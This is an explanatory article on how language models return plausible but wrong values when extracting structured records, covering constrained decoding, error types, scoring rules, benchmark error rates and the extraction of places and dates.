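# Plausible but Wrong Values in Structured Information Extraction by Language Models, and What Verification Catches

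## What does it mean for an extracted value to be plausible but wrong?

Structured extraction means filling a fixed set of named fields with information from a text. For example, a clinic might turn doctors' notes into rows of diagnoses and doses, or a disaster researcher might turn thousands of news reports into a table of floods, with a place, date and death toll for each. The task is older than language models. In 1993, entrants in the Fifth Message Understanding Conference, an evaluation of extraction programs, had to fill templates about business joint ventures. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, describe how the organisers scored the results against an answer key that people had written. Today a general-purpose language model can do this from a description of the fields, often without task-specific training.

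A plausible but wrong value fits its field and looks believable, but differs from what the text supports. Someone who reads the finished table without the source text is unlikely to spot it.

### From text to record

An extraction starts from a text, a schema and a prompt. The schema defines the fields, their types and their permitted values. Google's *Structured outputs*, part of its Gemini documentation, lists the usual types (strings, whole numbers, true-or-false values, lists) and narrower limits, such as a closed list of allowed strings, a date format, or a minimum for a number. If the schema's designer allows it, a field can also be null, meaning that the text does not give the value. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* requires the model to return every field in the schema, so a field that cannot be null gets a value even when the text has none.

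*A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) divides a good prompt, meaning the instructions given to the model, into context, task, constraints and output format. Its sample prompt, for papers on microbiomes, tells the model never to infer and to write "NR" where information is missing, so that readers can see what is missing. The model usually returns its answer as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, such as `{"place": "Santa Rosa", "deaths": 2}`.

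Left to itself, a model sometimes breaks the format, for instance by leaving out a required field. Schema-constrained decoding prevents this. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The decoding software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one, as *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability is

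p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summing over all u in A, if t is in A; otherwise p′(t) = 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is filling in the deaths field of a flood record. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark that would open the phrase "two missing", 0.3 to the digit 2 and 0.1 to null. The field allows only whole numbers and null, so the mask removes the quotation mark, and the probabilities rise to 0.75 for 2 and 0.25 for null. The record is now guaranteed to be valid, but the mask has removed the most faithful continuation.

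Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small open models on 14 structured-output tasks with and without such constraints. The constraints raised the share of outputs that fit the schema to 100% for every model, from between 78.6% and 100% depending on the model. They also corrected some content errors. Two models that had written receipt prices as text gave the right values when they had to write numbers. But on a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model still produced only the search, which the schema allowed, and another model produced both but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email.

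Researchers disagree about whether constraining the output to a schema damages its content. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* argues that it often lowers correctness on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, while *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that it does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. This disagreement is secondary for extraction, because even a harmless constraint enforces only the schema and does not guarantee that the values are true. Google tells developers to validate the values themselves, and OpenAI warns that outputs "can still contain mistakes". Sharpton and colleagues describe one such mistake as a "fabricated but schema-valid value".

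### An invented flood report

The following invented report is dated Thursday 14 May 2026 and reads, in full: "Officials from San José met on Tuesday after floodwater entered homes in Santa Rosa last weekend. Two people are missing." A model has to fill five fields about the flood.

| Field | Value returned | Format rule | What the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Santa Rosa | any string | Santa Rosa |
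| Region | California | any string, or null | null |
| Country | United States | a name from a list of countries, or null | null |
| Event date | 12 May 2026 | a calendar date, or null | the weekend of 9–10 May 2026 |
| Deaths | 2 | a whole number from 0 upwards, or null | null |

A validator would accept the record because every value passes the format check. California is a string, the United States is on the list of countries, 12 May 2026 is a real date and 2 is a whole number.

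Only the place is right. Nothing in the two sentences puts Santa Rosa in California rather than Costa Rica, which also has a Santa Rosa and a San José. The date is that of the meeting, Tuesday 12 May, and the water came in the weekend before. A field for a single day can't hold a weekend exactly, which is a fault of the schema, but 12 May is wrong on any reading. The number of deaths should be null, because two people are missing and no deaths are reported. Zero would also be wrong, since the report doesn't establish that everyone survived.

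The right-hand column is a reference record, the record that human annotators judge correct and against which evaluators score the output.

### Four different faults

Sometimes the text contradicts the value. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a meeting about a new product. The correct target age was "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35", which is just as believable and has the same form. The death toll of 2 also belongs here, though the flood report does not rule out that somebody else died. The only two people the toll could be counting are missing according to the report, but the record treats them as dead.

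An unsupported value is one that the text does not establish, whether or not it is true. California is unsupported but may well be correct. Other unsupported values are invented. *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software* describes a pilot that asked four chatbots to name the statistical software used in five articles. For a narrative review that had used none, one chatbot answered "R 3.3.0; SAS 9.3" and another "SPSS 25.0". The researchers supplied article identifiers, and it is unclear whether the chatbots ever had the full texts, so the pilot is better evidence of what an invented value looks like than of how well chatbots extract information.

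A value can also be correct but attached to the wrong event. The report does give the date 12 May, but for something else. *LA-RL* (2026), a paper on training models for extraction, lists "Argument attached to wrong event" among its ten error types for events, where an argument is a detail such as a time or a participant. Such a value conflicts with the text when the whole sentence is read, but it deserves separate treatment because a search of the report for "Tuesday" will succeed.

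An omission occurs when the text gives a value that the record lacks. If the model had returned null for the event date, it would have lost information that a reader can recover from the report. For this reason, *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a field that holds a value, one that holds an explicit null, and one that is absent from the output. An omission is not a plausible but wrong value, because it doesn't give the reader a false value to believe. Omissions still matter here because a model or a check can always avoid wrong values by leaving more fields empty.

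The distinction between contradicted and unsupported content comes from research on automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material in the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material that can't be inferred from it. In one example, an article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected as a candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination. Another summary said the election was in 2016, which was correct but extrinsic because the article didn't give the year.

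In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined in 2020, over 90% of such additions, called extrinsic hallucinations, were false. A more recent survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), says they can often be accurate. These findings are compatible because a model with more knowledge of the world will add correct information more often. The 2020 systems were small by present standards, and the ones pretrained on general text already had the highest share of true additions.

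A guess that turns out to be true can still do harm in a database record. Maynez and colleagues accept background knowledge in a summary if it is factual and improves the summary, but a database row is meant to record what a particular source established. Even if California is right for one Santa Rosa, a model that guesses this way will put the next Santa Rosa in California too, whether or not that is correct, and the two rows will look equally well founded.

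### When inference is wanted

Inference is not in itself an error. Converting "last weekend" in a report dated 14 May to 9–10 May requires inference, and a record without it would be poor. Maynez and colleagues explicitly do not count paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination.

How much inference to allow depends on the task. In *ConstructCIE*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of 530 construction accident reports in which models must find causes, often from implicit evidence. In one report, two workers ride in the cargo area of a van that has no rear seats or safety belts. The annotators classified the missing seats and belts under the condition of protective equipment, which the report itself does not do. A model that made no inferences would fail at this task. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), by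 contrast, the annotators deliberately recorded only the explicit information in descriptions of laboratory syntheses. The models kept adding implicit details, apparently from knowledge of how such experiments usually go. These additions were errors under the annotation rules, even though a chemist might call some of them sensible.

A workable test is whether careful readers who hold the text, and whatever context the task allows, would all have to arrive at the same value. The weekend passes. California fails, since a reader in Costa Rica could reasonably arrive somewhere else. If the instructions also supplied the name of the newspaper, and it was a local paper in northern California, then California might pass. The designer therefore has to settle what counts as part of the source before anyone can call a value unsupported. (Why models fill such gaps at all is a separate question.)

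### Fabrication and misreading

Many wrong values are based on words that really appear in the source text. Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) plan to extract symptoms from medical notes. Their protocol, *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, distinguishes *hallucination*, which is output that does not correspond to the input text or the schema, from *modelling error*, which is a mistake within the permitted outputs. The model must tag each symptom in the original note, and a program then discards any tagged words that do not occur there verbatim. A value that passes this check can still be wrong. For example, a note may say that the patient denies joint pain, and the model could tag the words "joint pain" but mark the symptom as present.

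In the flood record, California and the United States are fabrications in this sense. The date and death toll are misreadings, because the report contains the words "Tuesday" and "Two".

Most errors appear to be misreadings and gaps. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on material for systematic reviews and found that missing or incorrect data made up 91.4% of errors. Those models are old now, but *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction*, which includes GPT-5, also found that most of the faulty content distorted the source paper rather than being invented. Nguyen and colleagues report that models commonly choose the wrong passage as evidence, or start or end the passage in the wrong place.

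Studies define "hallucination" differently. Ferguson and colleagues use the word whenever the model gives a value where the reference record has null. The death toll of 2 is a hallucination under that rule, but under the distinction that Arvan and colleagues draw, it is a modelling error on words that are in the source text. Two studies of the same output could therefore report quite different hallucination rates.

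### Scoring the output, and scoring a check

*Precision* is the share of returned values that are correct. *Recall* is the share of values in the reference record that the model returned correctly. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

The flood record has five returned values, one of them correct, so precision is 20%. The reference record has two values, the place and the date, and the model got one right, so recall is 50% and F1 is 29%. In a real case, the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) returned 2,236 correct items and 608 wrong ones, and missed 485. Its precision was therefore 78.6%, its recall 82.2% and its F1 80.4%. Of the 608 wrong items, 498 were entries that the reference record did not have, and 110 were the right entry with a wrong value.

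As Chinchor and Sundheim point out, a wrong value in a field that should have had a different value counts against both precision and recall. A correct null counts toward neither, because they left out fields that were blank in both the key and the output. Otherwise, a weak program that left almost everything blank would have scored well. If the model had returned null for region, country and deaths, its precision would have risen from 20% to 50%, but only because it would have returned three fewer wrong values.

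Whether a value counts as wrong also depends on what counts as a match. Singh and colleagues require exact equality, so "United States" scores zero when the reference has "American". Ferguson and colleagues let each field have its own rule. An identifier must match exactly, an amount can differ slightly, and a company's name only has to match in meaning.

Precision and recall describe the extraction, so a check on it needs its own measures. A check is any procedure that flags some extracted values as suspect, whether by comparing them with the source, running the model again or asking another model. Its *catch rate* is the share of wrong values that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct values that it flags. The *residual error* is the share of wrong values among those it does not flag.

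Take 1,000 extracted values, of which 100 are wrong. A check flags 70 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

- Catch rate: 70/100 = 70%.
- False alarm rate: 45/900 = 5%.
- Values let through: 1,000 − 70 − 45 = 885, of which 30 are wrong.
- Residual error: 30/885 = 3.4%.

The check cut the error from 10% to 3.4%, but it also flagged 115 values that a person or program must then handle. Of those, 45 were correct, and they become omissions if the software simply replaces flagged values with null.

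No single one of the three figures is enough to judge a check by. One that flags everything has a catch rate of 100% and is useless. Residual error depends, besides, on how bad the extraction was to begin with. If e is the share of wrong values at the start, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

residual error = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

If 300 of 1,000 extracted values are wrong, the same check leaves a residual error of 11.9%. If only 20 are wrong, the residual error falls to 0.6%, but 49 of the 63 flags fall on correct values, so reviewers will spend most of their time checking values that were right.

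## How often are extracted values wrong?

Published error rates for extracted values range from under 1% to over 80%, partly because some fields and documents are much harder than others. Much of the spread also comes from how researchers count errors, so a rate means little without its scoring rule.

### Valid records with wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark (April 2026) scores the format of a record separately from the values in it. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared their records with reference records. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 printed or scanned pages and 115 meetings. The models received the pages and meetings as checked text, so the results exclude errors in reading images or transcribing speech.

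Their main measure is value accuracy. Every field in the reference record counts once, and every item in a list counts as a field of its own:

value accuracy = (reference fields where the model gave exactly the same value) / (all reference fields).

| Source | Best value accuracy | Best share of fully correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 52.6% |
| Text read from images | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 13.0% |
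| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | under 1% |

On the Wikipedia text, the median model's records fit the schema 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4's records fit it 99.97% of the time, but the model got only 82.5% of the values right.

The meeting transcripts are about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, and people in meetings seldom state a fact in one clear phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 46.4% on the transcripts, instead of 23.7%, under a softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words. But shared words are weak evidence of a right answer. The wrong target age from the product meeting, "25 to 35" for "15 to 35 years", would still get 57% credit.

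Exact matching overstates the error rate. It rejects "United States" for "American", "First of December" for "December 1st", and an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". List order also matters, because the scoring program compares lists position by position. A model that returns "composer, country music artist" for "country music artist, composer" scores zero out of two, and one extra item at the start of a list can cause every later item to be marked wrong.

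In an invented example, the reference record for a flood gives the country as "United States", the towns as Santa Rosa and Petaluma, the date as "2026-05-09" and the deaths as null. A model returns "USA", Petaluma and Santa Rosa, "9 May 2026" and 2 deaths. Only the death toll is wrong, since the other values differ from the reference only in form or order.

| Scoring rule | Values counted as wrong | Error rate |
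|---|---|---|
| Exact match, list order counts | country, both towns, date, deaths | 100% |
| Dates converted to one format, list order ignored | country, deaths | 40% |
| Match in meaning | deaths | 20% |

Singh and colleagues also score every value in a record as zero if the record breaks the schema, which affects the ranking on images. Gemma-4-31B ranks first there, with 99.5% of its records valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a value accuracy of 55.9%, with 78.6% of its records valid. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid records gives a rough accuracy within valid records of 68% for Gemma and 71% for Gemini. By this estimate, Gemma leads because more of its records follow the schema, not because it extracts values more accurately.

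The researchers switched off reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) wherever the provider allowed it, because they regard extraction as closer to looking things up than to solving problems. But the Wikipedia questions require a model to combine facts from different passages, and reasoning might help with that. The scores therefore come from a fast, cheap set-up and are probably not the best these models could achieve.

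The benchmark could favour particular models for two reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the reference records for the Wikipedia questions, and people then accepted or edited the drafts. It came fourth on those questions. The authors' company also sells Interfaze-Beta, which ranks sixth overall.

### What enforcing the schema changes

Singh and colleagues reran three models on the meeting transcripts with the schema enforced during decoding. Value accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and fell by 0.7 for GPT-5.4.

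Even these small changes seem to come from enforcement changing the number of valid records, since the models read the transcripts about as well as before. The same rough division gives 28% both before and after enforcement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% before and 24% after for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and 21% both times for GPT-5.4.

A test on emails found a less welcome effect. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, ran 22 open models, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 messages such as sick notes and IT support requests. GPT-4o had written each email from a finished record, and people then checked that the two agreed. The researchers tried several ways of asking for the record. The two most successful both put the schema in the prompt, and one of them also enforced it. The totals across all models were:

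| Outcome | Schema in the prompt only | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated failed outputs and cut omissions by more than half, but the number of wrong values and extra fields rose by 46%. Part of the rise occurred because outputs that would have failed outright now parse, so their mistakes are counted. But some records also got worse. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, produced 433 perfect records without enforcement and 364 with it. Whatever the cause, a program using these outputs rejects fewer records but accepts more wrong values.

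*LLMStructBench* also shows that a model can score well on individual values and still make errors in many records. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, both reached an F1 of 0.96 but got only about 52% of records entirely right. This F1 overstates how many values are exactly right, because a quarter of it rewards correct field names and the rest gives partial credit for strings that nearly match. The emails contain about six values each on average, so if errors were independent, 52% perfect records would mean that about 90% of values matched exactly.

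That 90% is too harsh, because one field asks for a description of an IT fault, and a record counts as wrong even if the model rewords the description faithfully. But the emails contain all the information the schema requires, so the test can't measure how often a model fills in a field when the text doesn't give the value.

### How to read a pass rate of 4.6%

The lowest score comes from ExtractBench (February 2026), where 4.6% of fields passed across all models. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 PDFs, including loan contracts, financial filings and research papers, with 12,867 values in the reference records.

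This figure counts missing output as well as misread values. Singh and colleagues quote it alone, which makes it look as if models misread nearly everything. Of 210 attempts, 103 produced no valid record, and every field in those attempts counted as a failure. Some responses were empty, some had a stray comma that made the JSON invalid, and some documents exceeded a provider's limit of 100 pages. No model produced a valid record for any of the financial filings, which have a 369-field schema and made up 84% of all the fields scored. Without the filings, the pass rate is 28.0%.

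The paper reports an accuracy of 72.9% for valid records alone, but it also reports that 844 of the 1,874 fields in those 107 records passed, which is 45%. It probably counted the fields inside lists differently for the two figures.

On tables of sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to scoring whole lists of athletes, where a difference in structure can fail the list even when most of the individual values are right. The 12.5% pass rate therefore does not mean that 87.5% of the values were wrong.

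The benchmark gives better evidence about the effect of size. Models handled a 13-field schema for loan contracts of well over 100 pages but failed when the output was long. Such a failure wastes time, but an empty response is easy to notice.

Providers' own schema enforcement did not help with the large schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated the whole experiment using it, the share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the résumé schema as too complex or unsupported.

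### Newer models

Scores have risen since then, but the tests have also changed. In July 2026, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues at the extraction company LlamaIndex published an unrelated benchmark also called ExtractBench. It has 370 business documents, and its scoring ignores the order of records in a list and converts dates to one format. Codex with GPT-5.5, a coding agent that can reread the document and run programs on it, reached an F1 of 93.6%. LlamaIndex's own product scored highest, at 95.6%.

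Length still mattered a great deal for a model without such tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. The researchers found that such models often read the values correctly but stopped before the end of a long list. Much of the 72-point shortfall on the longest documents is therefore omission, and the values the model did extract may have been mostly right.

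Two of the scoring choices make these results look better. One is that a correct null earns credit, unlike in the Message Understanding Conference scoring. On a form with 100 fields, 60 of them blank, a model that returns null for all 60 and gets 30 of the other 40 right scores 90% if nulls count and 75% if they don't.

The other reason for caution is that the reference records may contain errors. For real documents other than scanned forms, a value went into the reference when several extraction systems agreed on it, and a reviewer settled only the disagreements. The researchers used systems from different families because related systems share mistakes, but if all of them still made the same mistake, the wrong value went into the reference.

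*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also from LlamaIndex, reports that by November 2026 many extraction systems scored above 95% on most existing benchmarks. It therefore tests systems on 100 deliberately difficult documents. A typical task is to trace links in a diagram and then apply percentages from it to amounts in a distant table. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of the 100 documents without error, Codex with GPT-6 Astra 59, and the best version of LlamaIndex's own product 56.

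A failure rate of 39% per document can occur even when the error rate per value is low. The documents with charts and maps have 54 values each on average. If each value had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a document with 54 values would have a 58% chance (0.99^54) of being entirely correct and a 42% chance of containing at least one error.

These documents also don't represent ordinary work. The researchers tested a group of extraction systems on each document, looked for tasks that few or none of the systems got entirely right, and made the easy tasks harder. The result shows that current systems still make errors on difficult material, but not how often they do so on an average invoice.

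### When people correct the output

For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) took 100 examples from the logs of a web-scraping tool, with web pages and schemas that users had supplied. GPT-5-nano filled in the records. Three of the authors then checked every value against the page and corrected the errors, whereas the right answers in a benchmark are usually prepared in advance.

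Correcting the 100 records meant changing 272 of 858 values (31.7%), removing another 44, and adding 23. Only 23 of the records needed no edits. All 100 had fit their schemas before correction, because the researchers had discarded any output that didn't.

The checkers also replaced harmless paraphrases with the page's own words and filled in values that the model had left out. The published total does not separate these changes from corrections of false values, such as invented prices, so it does not show that a third of the values were plausible but false. The total can also miss errors, because people who start from a draft tend to leave doubtful values alone. The paper does not report how much the checkers agreed with one another.

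The researchers then scored newer models against the corrected records. GPT-5.6 got 0.595 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.499, both below GPT-5-nano's 0.640. These results are probably weak evidence of which model reads better, because the score for text fields measures overlap in wording, and the corrected records still contained much of GPT-5-nano's wording. Brach and colleagues warn against treating the score as the share of correct values.

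Their larger dataset allows a rough cross-check. For thousands of pages, the researchers had both the original response, usually from GPT-4o-mini, and a new one from GPT-5-nano. The two gave different values for 74.4% of the fields they shared, mostly because of wording, missing details or different ways of marking a blank. A third model estimated that about 19% of these differences, or 14% of all shared fields, were substantive, such as a different number or person. In each of those cases, at least one model was wrong unless the page supports both answers. No one has checked the third model's judgements against human ones, and several of the authors work for the company behind the tool.

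### Medical records: error by field

An average over all fields leaves out most of what a user needs to know. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to extract up to 61 fields per patient from German notes on 100 men with prostate cancer. They took the most common of five answers. Across all fields, 83.6% of values matched the hospital's research database for the first 90 patients, whose notes the researchers had used to develop the prompts, and 83.8% matched for the remaining ten.

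The planned start date of treatment matched in 98% of cases. The date of an ECOG score (a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life) matched least often, in 17%. Both fields are dates, so the field type can't explain the difference. The start date has a clear definition and a usual place in the notes, whereas other dates can appear several times, contradict each other, or leave out the day, as in "08/22".

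The study site and tumour type matched every time, but both were the same for every patient, so a program could have filled them in correctly without reading the notes.

For the first 90 patients, the model and the database had conflicting values in 8.1% of all comparisons, though some of these conflicts may be due to mistakes in the database. In another 6.8%, the model gave a value where the database had a blank or "unknown", and in 1.5% the model missed a value that the database had. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better overall. It matched the database in 82.2% of comparisons and more often gave values where the database was blank.

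In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, Lee, Vaid and colleagues (2025) asked a small, now outdated model 12 questions about each of 84 thyroid cancer reports. The model did well on simple categories, agreeing with both human reviewers on whether the cancer had invaded the lymphatic vessels in 100% of reports, and the blood vessels in 99%. Agreement fell to 82% on the size of the main tumour. The model often gave the size of something else in the report, such as the whole thyroid lobe. These errors are misreadings, since the number does appear in the text.

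Even answers to yes/no questions can be wrong. Agreement was only 82% on whether the patient had a second thyroid cancer. A high score can also be easy to get. If the answer was no in 90% of reports, a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. The lowest figure in the study, 75% on whether lymph nodes from the neck were present, is unreliable because three related agreement rates cannot all be right: the model reportedly agreed with one reviewer in 76% of reports and with the other in 100%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other in 99%.

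The highest accuracy comes from a study in children's urology. *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 to extract four short anatomical descriptions from surgical notes. An engineer with long experience of clinical data checked the extracted values for 500 cases against the notes. Accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.6% for three of the fields and 93.4% for the fourth.

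The task suited the model. It had to find a description and could stay close to the original words, without choosing among several dates or working out a cancer stage. It also had to return the passage it used. Any false or invented content earned zero, but an incomplete description earned partial credit. There was only one checker. An error rate of about 1% is therefore believable for fields like these, but it would be risky to expect the same for a diagnosis date.

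### When the reference record is wrong

The human entries contain errors too. In the study by Nachbar and colleagues, a medical physicist checked the hospital's own database entries for the ten test patients and found that about 7.5% needed correction. Some were wrong, and others were blank or "unknown" even though the notes gave a value.

Errors in the reference usually make a model look worse than it is. Let e be the share of values that the model gets wrong and r the share that the reference gets wrong. Let b be the share where both are wrong, and s the share where both give the same wrong value. The measured error is the share of values on which the two disagree:

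measured error = e + r − b − s.

A perfect model has e = 0, so b and s are also zero and its measured error is r. If 7.5% of the database's entries are wrong, the model appears to be wrong in 7.5% of cases. If a model is actually wrong in 5% of cases, and its errors are independent of the database's and never give the same wrong value, its measured error is 5 + 7.5 − 0.4 = 12.1%, more than double its true error rate.

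The bias reverses when the model and the reference make the same errors. If both are wrong in the same 10% of cases and give the same wrong value each time, the measured error rate is zero. Benchmarks risk this when they build reference records from a model's drafts or from agreement among models, as several of those above do to some degree.

The ECOG dates show the usual direction of the bias. The database had no ECOG date at the start of treatment for 24 patients, so each date the model gave for them counted as a mismatch. When the researchers checked the notes, they found a date for 23 of the 24 patients, but only 14 of the model's dates were correct. One of the wrong dates was 1 January 1901, apparently the placeholder for an unknown date. The error rate on these cases was therefore 10 out of 24, or 42%. Comparison with the database gave 100%, and counting all 23 dates as correct would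 have given 4%.

Even when the researchers compared the model's values with the corrected entries for the ten test patients, only 83.8% still matched. Most of the mismatches must therefore be the model's errors, although ten patients are too few to be conclusive.

### Is there a typical rate?

For clearly defined fields in short documents, a good current system will probably get a few per cent of values wrong. This estimate is based on the scores of around 95%, measured ignoring differences in order and date format, and on the hand check in urology. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell extraction, and much of the rest from single hospitals. Where a text offers several candidates for a field, or where the value takes interpretation, error rates of 10 to 20% are common in the studies above, and some fields have far higher rates. Many of those studies used models that are now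 old or small, so today's best systems should do better on the same texts, but it is unclear how much better because nobody has rerun the medical audits with them.

There is no meaningful single error rate for all extraction. The rate per value differs from the rate per record, and documents chosen for their difficulty produce a different rate from a week's ordinary mail. Even for the same outputs, the rate depends on whether scorers accept "USA" for "United States" and whether they count fields correctly left blank.

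Anyone who needs the error rate for a particular table therefore has to measure it for each field, by checking a random sample of values against the sources. The sample doesn't have to be huge, but a small one gives an imprecise estimate. Ten errors in 200 checked values give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9%. If 300 checked values contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 wrong values in a table of a million.

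## What goes wrong when a model extracts where and when something happened?

Locations are among the harder fields to extract because putting an event on a map takes six successive steps. A system has to find the toponyms (the place names in the text), decide whether each one refers to a place or an institution, and decide whether the event happened there. It then geocodes the name, which means matching it to a particular place on the map, by choosing among the places that share the name, giving the chosen place the right extent and attaching coordinates. If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 74% of the locations would be right (0.95^6).

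Usually a language model extracts place names from the text, and a conventional geocoder then looks them up in a gazetteer, a database of place names with their coordinates and administrative units. Some errors arise in the handover between the two. In the invented flood report, "Santa Rosa" is the right value for the place field, but a geocoder that receives only that name may return a different Santa Rosa.

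### Telling places from institutions

Current models are good at finding place names. Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025) tested this on 467 English documents about aid operations in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*. They wanted only *literal* toponyms, which refer to a location, and not *associative* ones, which use a place name to refer to something connected with the place. In one of their examples, a sentence begins with "The US Embassy in Nairobi" and later mentions organisations "in the US". "Nairobi" and the second "US" are literal, but the first "US" is associative because it describes an embassy in Kenya. A model that returns the list "Nairobi, US" may have interpreted the sentence correctly, but the list doesn't show which "US" it extracted.

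The researchers asked models either to list the names or to copy out the text with markers around each name. With partial overlaps counted as matches, GPT-5 found 99% of the literal toponyms when it copied the text (recall), and 87% of the names it marked were correct (precision). For the older GPT-4o, switching from lists to copying raised recall from 86% to 96% but cut precision from 90% to 75%.

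Cafferata and colleagues suggest that copying makes it harder to skip a name but easier to mark an institution by mistake. However, the copying version received passages of 200 to 500 characters and the list version 1,000 to 2,000, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The annotators had also used GPT-4o's lists to correct the reference record, which may favour the list version slightly.

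The false places clustered in Europe, where 73% of the names GPT-5 marked were not literal toponyms, compared with 17% in Africa. Fewer than 2% of the true toponyms were in Europe, so a few mistakes could raise the European rate. These mistakes probably occurred because European names in aid reports often belong to donors and agencies. A map made from this output would show crisis activity in countries that only funded the response.

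### Deciding whether the event happened there

A model can extract a real place that is named in a report but is not where the event happened. The flood report mentions San José because officials came from there, and nothing in it suggests that San José flooded. An earthquake report might name the epicentre, the fault, the damaged towns and the city where ministers met afterwards.

The most detailed evidence on such errors comes from a study of documents in PreventionWeb, the online library of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). In *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read up to 12,000 characters of each of 10,000 documents and record the hazard, dates and affected places for every disaster it found. The geocoder Nominatim then looked up the places in OpenStreetMap, a free map database. This produced 3,572 event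 records from 1,913 documents.

The prompt was strict. An affected place had to be one that the disaster had directly hit, for example by flooding or damaging it, and the date had to be that of the disaster, not of a publication or meeting. The researchers still found six recurring kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example from the output | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong role | Earthquake, 1976, with the Motagua Fault as the only place | The fault is a possible origin of the earthquake, and no damaged town appears |
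| Description instead of a name | "Brisbane River catchment area" | Faithful to the text, but the gazetteer has no such entry |
| Overlapping units | Earthquake, 1988, in both Spitak and Armenia | One event covers a town and a whole country |
| Possible publication date | Drought, 2018, Cape Town, from a document of 2018 | The year may come from the document's own date |
| Half-resolved relative date | "past two years before 2010-10" | Software may read this as October 2010 |
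| Date as a phrase | "summer 2007", "1970s" | Often faithful, but hard to sort or compare |

The list describes kinds of failure but gives few frequencies. Overlapping units were rare, with four cases in 3,572 records.

Human annotators rejected the Motagua Fault record, a record that placed a landslide at the Hunza River, and one that gave an oil rig and Louisiana's coastal waters as its locations. The instructions may have been partly responsible, because they allowed fault lines where the source presents them as the most specific affected location and asked for the facility where an industrial accident happened. Either rule could reasonably be read as allowing what the model did. Most schemas need a clearer distinction between where a disaster started and what it affected.

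Even so, language models are much better at this step than the programs they replace. Andreozzi and colleagues ran spaCy, an older kind of name recogniser, on 171 documents in which annotators had found an event. It extracted places from the sentence that mentioned a hazard and the sentences on either side. Only 23% of the places it returned matched the annotators' list, compared with 78% for GPT-5.

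### Choosing among places of the same name

In the phrase "Paris, just south of Chicago", the mention of Chicago rules out the capital of France. "Paris" probably means Paris, Illinois, although that city is about 250 km from Chicago, farther than "just south" suggests. If the extraction model passes only "Paris" to the geocoder, however, the geocoder will probably return the French city.

Models themselves also tend to choose the more famous place when several share a name. In *GPSBench*, a test of models' knowledge of coordinates and geography, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked models which town in a list lay far from the rest. One list included Rye in Australia, but a model treated it as the English town and picked the wrong outlier.

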